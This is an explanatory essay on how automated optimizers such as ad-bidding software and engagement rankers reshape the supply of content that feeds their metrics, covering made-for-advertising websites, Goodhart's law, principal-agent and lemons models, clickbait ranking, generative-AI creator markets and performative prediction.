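# How automated optimizers reshape the ecosystems that supply their reward signals

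## How advertising is bought by software, and what made-for-advertising sites are

In programmatic advertising, software buys and sells advertising space one display at a time, in auctions that finish while the web page is still loading. It finances much of the open web, the part of the internet outside search engines and the large social platforms. Worldwide spending of this kind was $88 billion in 2022, about 11 percent of all advertising, according to the first instalment of the *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body.

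An advertiser spends this money to get extra sales, which are sales that would not have happened without the ad. Auction software cannot observe an extra sale, so the advertiser gives it a number it can observe, such as clicks, and the software buys whatever improves that number. The software is an optimizer, the number is its proxy, and the extra sales are the target. Each purchase pays the website that improved the number, and almost anyone can open a website. By the early 2020s, an industry of sites existed almost entirely to improve these numbers. The trade calls them made-for-advertising (MFA) sites.

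### The path of one impression

An impression is one display of one advertisement to one visitor. When a visitor opens a page, code in the page contacts a supply-side platform (SSP), the software through which publishers auction their advertising space, and the SSP sends a bid request to possible buyers. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (Binns, 2022) lists what the request contains: the address of the page, the category of the site, details of the device and browser, identifiers that let bidders recognise a visitor they have seen elsewhere, and sometimes an inferred gender or location.

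The bidders are demand-side platforms (DSPs), which buy on behalf of advertisers. Each DSP combines the request with any data it has about the visitor, estimates how likely the impression is to produce the result its client asked for, and returns a price. No person has time to look at the page. For example, Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for DSPs* includes a required field that sets the deadline for bids in milliseconds. The highest bid wins, and the browser loads the winner's ad.

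After an ad is served, the buyer's software receives measurements of the impression. Google's *OpenRTB Integration* describes a tracking address that the buyer sends with its bid and that is triggered when the impression becomes billable. Ad-verification companies check whether the ad was visible, whether the visitor appears to be a person or a bot, and whether the page is suitable for a brand. Other code reports any click or later purchase. The DSP uses these measurements to price the next impression. Google's *Automated bid strategies*, a help page for its own DSP, warns that the bidding algorithm can take up to four weeks to calibrate.

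The whole loop can run without anyone on the buying side reading the article. This worry predates the auctions. In the early 2000s, according to Binns, advertisers who bought leftover space through intermediaries already found it hard to tell where their ads appeared, and a large measurement industry later developed to show them whether their money was well spent.

### What the bidder maximises

The advertiser chooses the number the software optimizes. Google's help page lists clicks, conversions (purchases, sign-ups or other results the advertiser counts), viewable impressions, and videos that play to the end in view with the sound on, among others. The advertiser can also cap the average CPM, the price of a thousand impressions. Under the setting that Google expects to work best in most cases, the software keeps raising its bid until it can spend the whole budget or reaches that cap. Google's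 *Custom bidding overview* describes another option, in which advertisers write their own scoring rule.

The standard metrics are only indirect measures of extra sales. A low CPM shows only that the space was cheap. An ad usually counts as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second, or two seconds for video, even if the reader is looking at something else. Clicks include accidental taps. A video can play to the end while muted in a corner of the page. Google's condition about sound excludes muted plays, but a video can still play with sound when nobody is watching.

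Attributed sales come closest to the target, and the gap there is easier to miss. Attribution is a rule that credits a sale to ads the buyer saw or clicked, whether or not they caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a DSP shows an ad to 1,000 people, that 20 of them were going to buy anyway, and that the ad persuades two more. Attribution can credit the ad with 22 sales when it caused two. Write $Y_i(1)$ for what person $i$ buys after seeing the ad and $Y_i(0)$ for what the same person would have bought without it. Then, under a rule that credits every buyer who saw the ad,

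$$\text{attributed sales} = \sum_i Y_i(1), \qquad \text{incremental sales} = \sum_i \left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

A bidder can increase the sales credited to an ad without increasing the sales it caused, known as incrementality, by finding people who were already about to buy. Measuring incrementality requires a comparison group that did not see the ad, and ordinary auction data doesn't include one.

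The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975 about monetary policy. It holds that a statistic that used to track something tends to stop tracking it once people try to influence the statistic. For example, viewability may be a decent sign of a good placement as long as nobody designs pages around it. Gaming is effort that raises the proxy but leaves the target unchanged or lowers it.

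Advertisers settle for weak proxies partly because of how their agents are paid. In 35 interviews that the investigative firm Kroll conducted for the ANA study, sources described agency bonuses that depend on how much the agency saves the client. Kroll points out that a thousand impressions for $5 can be a worse buy than 500 for $10, but one agency consultant, comparing two SSPs whose prices differed by 20 percent, would simply drop the more expensive one. Most of the people Kroll interviewed worked for intermediaries, who have their own reasons to blame the client, but the prices in the study are consistent with their account. The average CPM was $2.66, and after buying fees 17 percent of impressions cost less than a dollar per thousand.

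### A flaw in the measure, or a change in the supply

If the set of websites never changed, a bidder that maximises viewable impressions per dollar would buy too many cheap slots that pass the viewability test but that nobody looks at. This would waste a limited amount of money, because there are only so many such slots and competition among bidders would raise their price until they were no longer a bargain. An engineer could also study the flaw once and correct for it, because it would not change.

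Website owners learn from their revenue which slots sell and add more of them, and newcomers open sites that consist of little else. Extra demand therefore increases both the number of bad slots and their price, and the bidder faces a worse selection than the one it learned from. If the engineer corrects for the current flaw, the correction changes which slots make money, and the owners adapt again. The optimizer is then reshaping its supply ecosystem, meaning the people, sites and systems whose output generates its readings.

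MFA sites belong to this case. The complete version of ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study*, published in December 2023, cites figures from Jounce Media, a research firm that classifies ad supply. They show MFA sites growing from about 5 percent of web auctions in early 2020 to nearly 30 percent by mid-2023. Such growth would be hard to get from a fixed population of sites. The share of auctions overstates the share of spending, which was 15 percent in ANA's sample, because a page crammed with ads sets off many auctions per reader. Ordinary publishers respond to ad-tech incentives too, and Columbia Journalism Review's *The Guide to Advertising Technology* reports that these incentives have changed how news is produced.

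### What counts as a made-for-advertising site

The abbreviation MFA is older than these auctions and once stood for "made for AdSense", after Google's ad programme. In its current sense it circulated for months without a standard definition, as the trade publication Digiday reported, and buyers argued about it regardless. On September 26, 2023 ANA and three other trade bodies, the 4A's, the World Federation of Advertisers and the Incorporated Society of British Advertisers, published one. According to ANA's *Leading Trade Groups Define “Made For Advertising” Websites* (2023), such sites usually show some combination of five traits:

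- a high ratio of ads to content, usually at least twice the internet average, for example 30 percent or more on a desktop screen
- ad slots that reload rapidly, along with autoplaying video and slideshows that force the visitor through several pages of ads
- a high share of paid traffic, with little or no audience that arrives unprompted
- generic content, often syndicated, dated or recycled from elsewhere
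- poor, templated design

The definition gives a number only for the ad ratio and sets no minimum number of traits, so two careful people can disagree about a given site. The traits also differ in importance. Bought traffic is the main cost of the business, and the trade bodies say this is why the pages are crowded with ads, since the operator has to earn back what it paid for every visitor.

Buying visitors can be a legitimate practice. Digiday's *The case for and against publishers buying paid traffic* describes ordinary publishers who pay for clicks, hoping some visitors will subscribe or come back on their own. Chris Kane, Jounce Media's founder, calls the practice "probably a necessity" for any web publisher's long-term health. These publishers can wait years to earn back what they spent on a visitor, while an MFA operator has to earn it back during that visit.

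### The arithmetic of a bought visit

*Explaining made-for-advertising* (Rijo, 2026) illustrates the business with round numbers. The operator pays 5 cents for each click from a social network. Each click brings one visitor to a slideshow with six ads per page, and the visitor views eight pages, for a total of 48 impressions. At a CPM of $1.50, those impressions earn 48 × $1.50 / 1,000, or 7.2 cents. The operator keeps 2.2 cents per visit, or about $2,200 a day on 100,000 daily visits.

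For a visit that costs $c$ dollars and yields $n$ impressions, the margin and the break-even price are

$$\text{margin} = \frac{n \times \text{CPM}}{1000} - c, \qquad \text{CPM}_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{1000\,c}{n}$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $n = 48$, the break-even CPM is about $1.04. The margin is thin, so profit is very sensitive to price. If the CPM falls by a sixth, from $1.50 to $1.25, revenue drops to 6 cents and profit falls by more than half. Rijo notes that MFA supply grows when advertisers' budgets peak, as the formula would suggest.

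The formula also explains why the pages carry so many ads. The operator has little control over the CPM and can push the price of clicks down only so far, so it raises $n$, the number of ads per visit. An article with ten ads would need a CPM of $5 to repay a 5-cent visit. If every slot in Rijo's slideshow reloaded once, the count would double to 96 and the break-even CPM would fall to 52 cents. *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?*, an investigation by the ad-research firm Adalytics, counted at least 201 ads in one visit to a 52-slide slideshow on a Forbes subdomain that appeared to buy more than 70 percent of its readers. A normal Forbes article carried perhaps three to ten. At 201 ads, a 5-cent visit breaks even at a CPM of about 25 cents.

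Rijo's figures are illustrative, but their scale is plausible. PwC's *Impact of global web traffic on revenue of news publishers* estimated that a click was worth 6 to 8 cents to a news publisher in 2021 and 2022, counting all of the publisher's revenue. The slideshow earns about as much per visit from ads alone.

The illustration leaves out the cost of the content, which is now very small. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a single group that generated more than 200 sites with basic AI prompts. Rijo reports that a 200-domain network, quite possibly the same one, spent about $2.25 per article. At 2.2 cents a visit, an article earns that back after 103 visitors.

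### Why the filters let such sites through

Advertisers screen what they buy, but MFA sites pass because they have the properties the filters are designed to test for. Fraud filters look for invalid traffic, chiefly bots, and the visitors to an MFA site are mostly real people who clicked on a headline. Brand-safety filters look for offensive or dangerous material, which a slideshow about kitchen storage doesn't contain. Viewability checks test whether ads are on the screen, and these ads are. Rapid reloading also increases the number of impressions that pass. A slot that stays in view for a minute and reloads every 15 seconds yields four viewable impressions from one reader.

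Rijo points out that nothing in the bid request marks a site as MFA, and that most such sites are technically legitimate sellers. Some also hide most of their ads from people who type in the address directly, so a buyer who checks a site that way may see relatively few ads.

The sites are also cheap. ANA's December report found that CPMs were 25 percent lower on MFA sites than elsewhere, and concluded that the combination of low prices and good scores makes the sites attractive to DSP bidding algorithms. The same report cites Jounce Media's estimate that ads on these sites are at least 50 percent less likely than the internet average to receive credit for a sale. These figures come from different data, so combining them gives only a rough comparison. If viewability is equal, a dollar spent on an MFA site rather than an ordinary one buys about a third more viewable impressions (1 / 0.75) but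 at most two-thirds as many credited sales (0.5 / 0.75). A bidder set to maximise viewable impressions should therefore favour MFA sites, while one set to maximise attributed sales should mostly avoid them, even though attribution is also a flawed proxy. ANA acknowledges that some advertisers who sell directly from the ad may still find the sites worth their price.

### The five features of a feedback structure

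The choice of proxy is one part of a wider arrangement that connects an optimizer to the people who supply its readings. That arrangement, the feedback structure, has five features. On the open web they look like this:

- Who produces the signal? The site does, through its layout, its reload rate and the visitors it buys.
- Who measures it? Verification companies and the DSP, which record properties of the display and of the visitor. They are separate from the site, but the page they measure is one that the site's owner designed.
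- Who earns money from it? The site, and the intermediaries as well. DSP and SSP charges made up most of the 29 percent of each ad dollar that went on transaction costs in ANA's December report.
- Who may enter? That depends on the SSP. The MFA share of spending ran from under 1 percent at some SSPs to 70 percent at others, which ANA attributes to different standards for accepting publishers.
- Does the payer ever see the final outcome? Seldom. Kroll's sources said that the effect of a campaign is hard to measure, and that buyers who stay within budget and hit their indicators count as successful.

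Contracts make the last problem worse. Kroll found that they generally cover only one step in the supply chain. The advertiser has a contract with its agency, the agency with the DSP, the DSP with the SSP, and the SSP with the publisher. The advertiser often has no right to see the terms of sales further along the chain.

The five features can vary independently, and changing one may have little effect if the others stay the same. If an SSP stops accepting new MFA sites but bidders keep paying for cheap viewable impressions, the publishers it already accepts still have a reason to add ad slots, as the Forbes subdomain suggests. An advertiser that starts running proper experiments learns which placements cause sales, but this affects what publishers supply only if it changes what the bidder pays for.

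## Models of producers who are paid by a metric

Economists studied the problem of paying by a metric long before software bought advertising, mostly as a question about wages. An employer wants good work, can measure only part of it, and has to decide how closely pay should follow the measurement. An advertiser whose bidding software pays for viewable impressions has much the same problem. Later models add producers who enter and exit the market, audiences who can leave, and tools that generate content for free. These additions change whether it helps to make the metric harder to game.

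### Pay that follows the measurement

Before Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), theory mostly treated a job as a single task. Their model gives the worker several tasks, or one task with several dimensions, so pay also affects how the worker divides attention between them. Teachers paid by test scores may stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing, and teach what the test covers instead. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or wear out shared machines. The model also covers activities that raise the measured result but that the employer doesn't want at all, such as manipulating the accounts. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

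A small version of the model takes only a few lines to solve. A producer chooses quality $q$ at a cost of $q^2/2$ and gaming $g$ at a cost of $g^2/(2k)$, so a larger $k$ means cheaper gaming. The buyer cannot tell the two apart. It pays $p$ for each unit of the metric $q + g$ and receives a true value of $q - bg$, where $b$ is the harm done by a unit of gaming. The producer therefore maximises

$$p(q+g) - \frac{q^2}{2} - \frac{g^2}{2k}$$

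Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $q = p$ and $g = kp$, and so

$$\text{metric} = p(1+k), \qquad \text{value} = p(1-bk)$$

With $p = 1$, $k = 4$ and $b = 0.5$, the producer supplies one unit of quality and four of gaming, so the metric is 5 and the value is −1. If gaming were impossible, both would be 1. With $k = 1$ instead, the metric is 2 and the value is 0.5, so the buyer still gets some value, but less than the metric indicates.

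The value is positive only if $bk$ is below 1. Pay changes the size of the value but not its sign. Doubling $p$ in the first case moves the metric from 5 to 10 and the value from −1 to −2, so a buyer who watches only the metric would conclude that the raise had worked.

How much should the buyer pay, then? If the producer's effort counts as a cost, as it does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, the joint surplus and the pay that maximises it are

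$$p(1-bk) - \frac{p^2(1+k)}{2}, \qquad p^* = \max\left(0, \frac{1-bk}{1+k}\right)$$

Without gaming, the best rate is 1. With $k = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ it is 0.25, and with $k = 4$ it is zero, so the buyer should pay a flat fee or nothing. This matches one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's main results, that a fixed wage can be optimal even when good objective measures exist and workers respond strongly to them. They also found that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure. The small version understates the harm from gaming, because gaming in it takes nothing away from quality ($q = p$ whatever $k$ is). If the producer had limited hours, easy gaming would also displace good work.

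Their other remedies are rules against the unwanted activity and job designs that give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. They note that a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. A site that sells ads by auction gets no fixed wage. It earns only when it sells an impression, so the remaining remedies are rules and better measurement.

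### Who stays in the market

At the chosen levels of quality and gaming, the producer earns $p^2(1+k)/2$, which at $p = 1$ is 1 for a producer with $k = 1$ and 2.5 for one with $k = 4$. If running a site also costs 2, only producers with $k = 4$ open one, and every supplier in the market delivers −1 to the buyer. Paying by the metric therefore selects the producers who are best at gaming, as well as changing how each producer behaves.

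The classic account of good suppliers leaving a market is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Akerlof considered buyers who judge goods by some statistic of the whole market. A seller who offers better quality raises that statistic slightly for everyone but gets only a small part of the benefit, and so has an incentive to sell poor goods.

The example is used cars, and "lemons" is American slang for bad ones. Quality $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at $x$ and a buyer values it at $1.5x$, so every car is worth more to a buyer. But only the owner knows $x$. At a price $P$, only owners with $x \le P$ sell, so the average quality on offer is $P/2$, which a buyer values at $0.75P$. This is below $P$ at every positive price, so nobody trades.

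It's easier to see why if the price falls in steps. A buyer who expects the average of all cars offers 1.50. Owners of cars better than 1.5 withdraw, which lowers the average to 0.75 and the next offer to about 1.13. More owners withdraw, and this repeats until no cars are left. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would change hands, for an average gain of 0.5 per car. It follows, as Akerlof points out, that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

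A publisher that pays reporters and sells its space at a price set by viewability is like the owner of a good car in Akerlof's used-car market. But the advertising market hasn't unravelled as Akerlof's does. Spending has grown, and so has the share of auctions held by made-for-advertising (MFA) sites. There are probably two reasons. First, Akerlof's stock of cars is fixed, so quality falls only because good sellers leave, whereas anyone can open a new website. Second, Akerlof's buyers know the true average quality and cut their offers to match, while buyers who discount too little keep a bad market going and can make it grow. Advertisers seem to discount only in part, since they cut their offers for MFA impressions by less than those impressions' poor record on credited sales would justify.

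Akerlof expected private institutions to appear where they could recover some of the lost trade, and described merchants who profit by identifying quality. Private marketplaces, which are auctions open only to invited buyers and chosen publishers, play roughly this role in advertising. He also warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power.

### Ranking by engagement when users can leave

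In both models so far, the buyer pays by the metric and can't inspect the goods. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies a feed whose users can at least refuse what it offers. The optimizer is a ranking system that maximises engagement, such as clicks, shares or watch time.

Two or more creators each make one item, choosing its quality $q$ and its gaming $g$. A user then arrives. The platform knows the user's tastes and recommends the item with the highest engagement score among those the user would accept. The user consumes it only if its utility is at least zero, zero being what the user could get elsewhere. The creator of the recommended item earns 1, and the others earn nothing, although all of them have already paid for production. In the running example, which is loosely based on Twitter,

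$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{utility} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma g$$

Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for gaming, $\alpha$ is the utility of an item that took no effort to make, and $\gamma$ is the effort that gaming takes relative to quality. $\gamma$ is below 1 because making a tweet more offensive takes a few words, while checking its facts takes time. The engagement score is the same as the metric in the small model above, with $1/t$ in place of $b$.

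Gaming raises the score with less effort than quality does, so a creator uses it up to the limit of what the user will accept. Beyond that limit, the creator must add $1/t$ units of quality for each further unit of gaming, or the user leaves. So the items with the most gaming also have the highest quality, and even good articles get clickbait headlines. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance. If tolerances differ, they prove it only among items aimed at the same type of user.

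They checked the prediction on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured gaming by the anger a reader saw in a tweet, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favourites. The rank correlation between the two was 0.131 in the personalised feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed it was 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

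This is weak evidence. The paper acknowledges that the correlations are small and suggests that different people may use the anger scale differently. A bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. If angry tweets attract favourites because they are angry, the data would look the same even if creators put no extra work into them.

### Why costlier gaming can lower quality

Immorlica and colleagues give a closed-form solution for users with equal tolerance, and the table applies it to two creators with $t = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. "Quality ranking" is an idealised platform that can observe $q$ directly, and "Random" is a platform that picks at random among acceptable items. Gaming earns creators nothing under either rule, so its cost doesn't affect the results.

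| Ranking rule | Cost of gaming ($\gamma$) | Average quality consumed | Average engagement | Average user utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the cost of gaming, $\gamma$, rises from zero to half the cost of quality, the quality that users consume falls by almost four-fifths. The prize is worth 1, so no creator will spend more than 1 on quality and gaming combined. If gaming is free, the most ambitious item has quality $q = 1$ and gaming $g = 2$, and the whole budget goes on quality. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the most ambitious item has $g = 4/3$, which costs 2/3 and leaves only 1/3 for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality consumed always falls as gaming gets costlier in this setting, and that engagement ranking matches quality ranking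 on this measure only when gaming is free.

The small multitask model gave the opposite result. Making gaming harder (lowering $k$ from 4 to 1) left quality unchanged and raised the value from −1 to 0.5. The results differ because this contest assumes that users leave when their utility turns negative, so creators who game more must also provide more quality. Without that assumption, creators in the contest would produce no quality, because gaming always increases engagement with less effort.

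Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, since creators then waste less effort finding out how to game them. In the table's example, however, free gaming raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but lowers user utility from 0.08 to 0, because the added quality only compensates users for the added gaming. Publishing the rules here would therefore make the content better but leave users slightly worse off. Records of actual rule changes, discussed later, are a better guide to policy than either model.

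Immorlica and colleagues prove that when tolerances are equal and $\alpha$ is positive, users always do worse under engagement ranking than under random ranking. Random ranking gives creators no reason to invest in quality or gaming, so they do neither, and users get the baseline utility of 1. Under engagement ranking, competition among creators uses up nearly all of that utility. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, both rankings leave users with no utility. With two types of user, either ranking can be better. In their related example based on watch time, engagement ranking could beat random ranking only if the two types were fairly similar, and could do worse only if they were far apart.

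In the table, engagement ranking produces more engagement than quality ranking, 2.33 against 0.67, but this can reverse when users differ in how much gaming they tolerate. Suppose there are $N$ types of user with widely spaced tolerances. An item with enough gaming to win the tolerant users repels the others, so each creator has to aim at one type and can expect to win only about $1/N$ of the audience. That share justifies only a small investment in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case, with two creators and free gaming, in which engagement ranking produces less engagement than quality ranking. The proof covers large $N$, though their numerical estimates suggest that two types are enough. A ranking rule that maximizes engagement for any fixed set of items can therefore fail to maximize it once creators respond to the rule.

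### Whether advertisers walk away

The exit assumption suits a person scrolling through a feed reasonably well, although Immorlica and colleagues concede that real users can't always judge an item before consuming it. An MFA site has two audiences, visitors and advertisers, so the assumption has to be checked for each.

The operator is limited by the fact that visitors can leave. In Rijo's slideshow example, a visitor who gives up after four of the eight pages brings in 3.6 cents, less than the operator paid for the click, and the operator breaks even between five and six pages. But the operator needs only one visit, so it can meet this constraint with a slideshow that people keep clicking through and later regret. Immorlica and colleagues call content "moreish" when it keeps people watching after they have stopped getting anything out of it.

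Advertisers are further from the assumption. To meet it, an advertiser would have to judge each placement and drop those worth less than they cost. Few can do this, since they seldom see the page or the final outcome. An advertiser may still quit if the whole campaign disappoints, but this is a much weaker check on bad placements. As an invented example, suppose ordinary sites return $1.30 per dollar spent and MFA sites return nothing. If 15 percent of the money goes to MFA sites, as in ANA's sample, the campaign still returns about $1.11 per dollar and the advertiser stays. The campaign would lose money only if the MFA share rose above about 23 percent.

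Even then, the good sites would lose the budget along with the bad ones. A site that cut its ads would lose revenue and barely improve the campaign's average, which is the incentive Akerlof described. So the first two models fit the advertiser's side of the market better than *Clickbait vs. Quality* does. The surprising result about costly gaming probably doesn't apply there, and making gaming harder should help. This would change for an advertiser that measured incrementality site by site, or that kept an inclusion list (the only sites on which its ads may run) and removed sites that failed. Such an advertiser could leave a particular site, so the site would have to offer something in return for its ad load.

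### Competing on volume

In the models so far, each producer makes one item of some quality, but producers can also make more items. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) holds each creator's topic and quality fixed and lets creators choose how often to publish. The platform divides user traffic in proportion to the number of items, weighted by relevance, and can adjust how heavily relevance counts.

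With two creators and a constant cost $c$ per item, the solution is short. Let one creator's items carry $R$ times the weight of the other's. In equilibrium both publish the same amount, and their combined output is

$$\frac{2R}{(1+R)^2\,c}$$

If relevance doesn't count, $R = 1$ and the total is $0.5/c$. At $R = 9$ the better creator gets 90 percent of the traffic, and the total falls to $0.18/c$ because neither creator gains much by publishing more. Yao and colleagues prove more generally, for a single type of user, that more accurate matching always raises users' immediate satisfaction but reduces the total amount of content past some level of accuracy.

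Yao and colleagues treat the lost volume as a drawback because a platform needs a steady supply of new material. In their simulations, they scored a platform by satisfaction plus half of total volume, and found that loosening a nearly exact matching rule improved the score by more than 20 percent. Whether this is good advice depends on what the extra items are. On the open web, a bidder that gives little weight to page content is close to the case $R = 1$, where traffic goes to whoever publishes most. They call that case a "productivity arms race", and the term fits a business that makes money by adding slideshows.

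### Creators with generative AI

Generative AI lets creators produce each additional item at almost no cost. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) examines whether a platform can protect its mix of content by paying creators, assuming the platform cannot tell which items AI produced.

Creators and consumers in the model have the same spread of tastes. For example, they may all want pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, but differ on the breed, the pose and the background. A creator who works by hand pays a cost $c$ and makes an item of the creator's own preferred type. A creator who uses AI pays nothing and gets a random draw from whatever the AI system tends to produce, which covers some types too much and others too little. If $D(y)$ is the demand for type $y$, $S(y)$ is its supply and $s$ is the platform's commission, the creator of an item of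 that type earns

$$(1-s)\left(\frac{D(y)}{S(y)}\right)^{a}, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

Scarce types of content earn more. The platform's revenue is highest when supply matches demand for every type. Before AI, supply did match demand, provided the creators' share of revenue covered their costs. The payment scheme gives a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue reaches a threshold. It needs no AI detector, and it favours the types that AI undersupplies.

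Chaimanowong proves that no bonus of this kind can restore the original mix unless the AI system reproduces human tastes perfectly. Suppose the original mix did return. Supply would equal demand for every type, so every item would earn the same, and either all of them would get the bonus or none would. An AI item would then earn as much as a handmade one without costing $c$, so every creator would switch to AI, and the mix would become whatever the AI produces. Supply has to stay somewhat distorted, because people make the neglected types only if scarcity raises what those types earn.

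The platform can get as close to the original mix as it likes by paying enough, but that may not be its most profitable choice. In one worked example, consumers are split evenly between two halves of the market, the AI system neglects one half, and making an item by hand costs 0.15. If 10 percent of AI output falls in the neglected half, the most profitable bonus is about 0.09, and at 15 percent it is about 0.095. At 20 percent, the platform does best to pay no bonus and let AI produce everything, even though half the consumers want items from the neglected half and only a fifth of items fall there. An AI system that covers the neglected half better can therefore reduce the platform's incentive to support human work.

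A simulation with a poorly trained image-style generator (a diffusion model fitted to 2,650 data points) shows the same trade-off. A bonus raised the platform's revenue from 0.781 to 0.862 and its profit from 0.781 to 0.806. A more generous bonus raised revenue to 0.877, but profit fell back to 0.789. The simulated platform kept 90 percent of revenue, while Chaimanowong puts typical commissions at 30 to 45 percent. A platform with a smaller share gains less from each improvement in the mix, so the profit figures probably overstate the benefit of the bonuses. Separately, the distortion can build up if later AI systems train on the distorted supply.

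*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) examines a different effect of the same tools. An AI system that has learned from one creator's work, or can look it up, helps that creator's rivals. This improves everyone's content, but it also tempts creators to do less and rely on others' work. The paper shows that two common ways of dividing attention, giving it all to the best item or sharing it in proportion to quality, can then have no stable outcome, meaning that some creator always has a reason to change what they do.

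Their solution is to set a fixed maximum share of attention for each creator and to give the creator that share multiplied by the quality of their work. One creator's success then never reduces another's reward, and a stable outcome always exists. Suppose that two creators each have a maximum share of 0.5, and that full effort costs 0.3. A creator who works alone reaches a quality of 0.4 and receives 0.2, which is less than the cost of the effort. If both work, spillovers raise each one's quality to 0.8, and each receives 0.4. Both creators prefer this outcome, and it is stable. But it is also stable for both to do nothing, and the scheme alone doesn't get them to start working. Finding the best shares is computationally intractable in general, although Ohayon and colleagues give fast approximations for cases where spillovers are limited or follow a random pattern.

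The two AI models do not include gaming. In Chaimanowong's model, revenue comes from consumers who actually like an item, and in Ohayon and colleagues' model, the platform observes quality itself. Their schemes would need a measure of that kind to work. If a platform paid the same bonuses on a number that producers can inflate, it would in effect raise $p$ in the first model. With $k = 4$ and $b = 0.5$, every extra unit of pay in that model lowers the value by one.

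## Models of systems that retrain on data they have changed

The models so far keep the payment or ranking rule fixed while producers respond to it. Real optimizers also adjust to the producers. For example, a bidder's software keeps updating its estimates of which pages bring clicks, and site owners react to what it buys, so each new estimate is based on data that the previous one helped create.

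*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical model of this loop. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a loan applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

### When retraining settles

Suppose, as an invented case, that a bidder estimates how many clicks a thousand impressions on some type of page will bring. Left alone, the pages would bring 10. The more clicks the bidder expects, the more it pays, and owners respond by redesigning their pages to produce $s$ extra clicks for each click expected. The bidder then adopts the observed number as its next estimate:

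$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + s\,\theta_t$$

Starting from zero with $s = 0.5$, the estimates are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they settle at 20, where the bidder gets the 20 clicks it expects. With $s = 1.2$, they are 10, 22 and 36.4, and they keep growing until something outside the model, such as the budget, stops them.

In the general version, $\theta$ stands for the settings of a model, $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from deploying it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its error on a data point $z$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond:

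$$W\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$$

Here $W$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. In the click example, the sensitivity is $s$. Perdomo and colleagues then define two kinds of solution:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

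A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Roughly, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error around its minimum, and $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which the slope of the error can change as the data or the settings change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition in the click example is $s < 1$. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With $s = 0.5$, the distance halves each round, from 20 to 10, then to 5 and 2.5.

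Retraining can also cycle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A junk filter would behave like this if owners filled their pages with junk whenever the filter predicted clean pages, and removed it whenever the filter predicted junk.

They also ran a simulation with records of 18,357 loan applicants. A bank repeatedly retrained a model that predicted who would default, and applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. These changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change but did not settle when they were easy to change. The theoretical conditions for settling seem stricter than necessary, because a slower form of retraining, which takes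 one small step per round, settled in some runs even though no run met the condition proved for it.

The idea extends to generative models trained partly on the output of earlier ones. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports a proof that such retraining stabilizes if generated data make up a small enough part of the training set.

### A stable point can be a bad one

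At the stable point in the click example, the bidder's estimate is exactly right and stays the same from month to month, but only 10 of the 20 clicks would have happened without the bidder's influence. If the other 10 are accidental taps, the kind of gaming described in the multitask model, then half of the clicks the bidder measures are worthless, and checking the estimate's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

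Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that data collected at a stable point cannot refute the model that produced them, and compare such points to echo chambers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data, yet no computationally feasible test can tell their predictions from the true outcomes. Steady, accurate metrics are therefore poor evidence that a supply ecosystem is healthy.

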